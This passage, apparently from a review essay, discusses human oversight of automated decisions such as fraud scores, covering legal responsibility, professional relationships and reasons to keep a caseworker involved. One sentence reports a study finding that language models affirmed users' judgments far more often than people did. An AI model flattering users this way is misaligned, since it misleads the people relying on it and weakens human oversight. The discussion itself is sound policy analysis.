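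Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 as generally banning trivial monitoring for significant decisions, and they take "meaningful" involvement in current guidance to mean endpoint action. In their view, the lenders who used SCHUFA's scores were meant to perform an endpoint action but had reverted to trivial monitoring. They argue that involved interaction could have prevented this by making people engage with the case. That is plausible but untested on lenders, and the mixed results of cognitive forcing suggest that extra questions alone may not be enough.

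They also claim that making a decision easier to explain unavoidably makes it harder to assign responsibility for it. Each real question reveals something about what the system is doing, so a process with many questions is easier to explain. But after thirty exchanges between a person and a program, it is hard to establish which of them caused an error. A single approval at the end leaves the process opaque, but everyone knows who gave it.

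Opaque systems do face this trade-off, but other systems can avoid it. If the agency's software asks three questions, records the answers and then applies a published rule, an investigator can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the suspension still happens. That makes the process both explainable and attributable. The test fails if the program between the questions is unpredictable or has changed since the decision. The clarity of a single approval can also be misleading, and can create a moral crumple zone, because it identifies the last person to touch the decision, who may have the least information.

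Chiodo and colleagues look to English law on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, for cases where nobody can separate the causes of a harm. Workers had often breathed asbestos at several employers, and none could prove which exposure was to blame. In 2006 the House of Lords made each negligent employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of those employers, who would then divide the cost among themselves. The second rule would be better for a claimant harmed by a fraud score, since she would not have to sue the provider and the agency separately.

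### Relationships around the loop

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks this focus on one person and one machine misses much of what makes oversight work. Drawing on sociology, she argues that professional expertise develops through dealings with others and is not a fixed skill that someone carries from job to job. In her view, the quality of oversight therefore depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect.

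AI may weaken the first of these relationships. A caseworker who has a confident score may stop asking colleagues, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for them. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. She wants developers to study the workplace as well as consult experts, and professionals to help collect data and design the monitoring.

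She doesn't test her argument in the essay, but it fits some of the failures described earlier. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab recorded the change in a system that the people choosing targets did not use. Better software for either group might not have closed that gap.

Banks's account is in tension with the need for independent reviewers, because colleagues who talk constantly learn from each other but may also come to share the same mistakes. The agency could ask two caseworkers to record their views on the most serious cases separately and discuss them afterwards. This would keep the independence that Article 14(5) requires for biometric matches without isolating caseworkers.

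### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

A caseworker's relationship with the affected person matters even when it does not make decisions more accurate. If software made as many mistakes alone as it did with a caseworker, there would still be reasons to keep the caseworker, but they do not all support the same arrangement.

The dignity argument is that a person should not be treated as a mere data point. The score of 83 places the claimant in a group of people with mismatched incomes, but she is asking someone to consider what happened to her in March. Levitina lists dignity and autonomy among the rights that automated decisions threaten. The argument is strongest when the decision is a judgment of someone's honesty, as with a fraud flag, and weaker for a routine renewal. It gives little support to the hurried signature, because a caseworker with two minutes and no payslips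 is not considering the claimant as an individual either. A wrongful suspension is also an indignity, so if a human process makes more errors, the moral harm they cause counts against its benefits.

The right to be heard requires that a claimant be able to put her side to somebody who can understand it and change the decision. A letter inviting her to reply gives only the appearance of a hearing if nobody reads the reply. People may accept an unwelcome result more readily after a fair hearing, but the hearing has value even if they don't, because it recognises that they are entitled to an answer.

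Contestability means that the claimant can have the decision reopened. A person is necessary when the claimant disputes the rule itself, for example by arguing that back pay should not count as March income, because a program that applies the rule cannot decide whether it is fair. Levitina argues more broadly that the final judge of a contested automated decision could not logically be another automated system. Logic alone does not prove this, since a second program with access to the payroll could correct a plain factual error.

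Answerability requires someone who can give reasons, accept criticism and put things right, but that person need not have made the individual decision. The UK Home Office suspended software for sorting visa applications after critics accused it of "entrenched racism" for treating nationality as a risk factor. The people who approved the system could have answered for that choice, but an official who handled one application could not. Requiring a signature on every file may even reduce answerability if it lets the people who approved the system blame whoever signed.

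These reasons favor a real hearing on request over a quick look at every case, and a hearing may also improve accuracy. In the earlier example, software made 10,000 decisions with 200 errors, and a reviewer who checked them all raised the number of errors to 276. Suppose instead that all 200 errors went against claimants and she reviews only the 200 decisions that claimants contest, of which 100 are wrong. She corrects 60 errors and overturns two right decisions, which leaves 142 errors. She probably does better than that, because the claimants bring documents that the software never had.

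The other 100 people with wrong decisions never complain. Some may not have understood the letter, and others may be ill or afraid of the agency. A right that applies only when someone asks protects them least, so the agency has to look for their cases itself.
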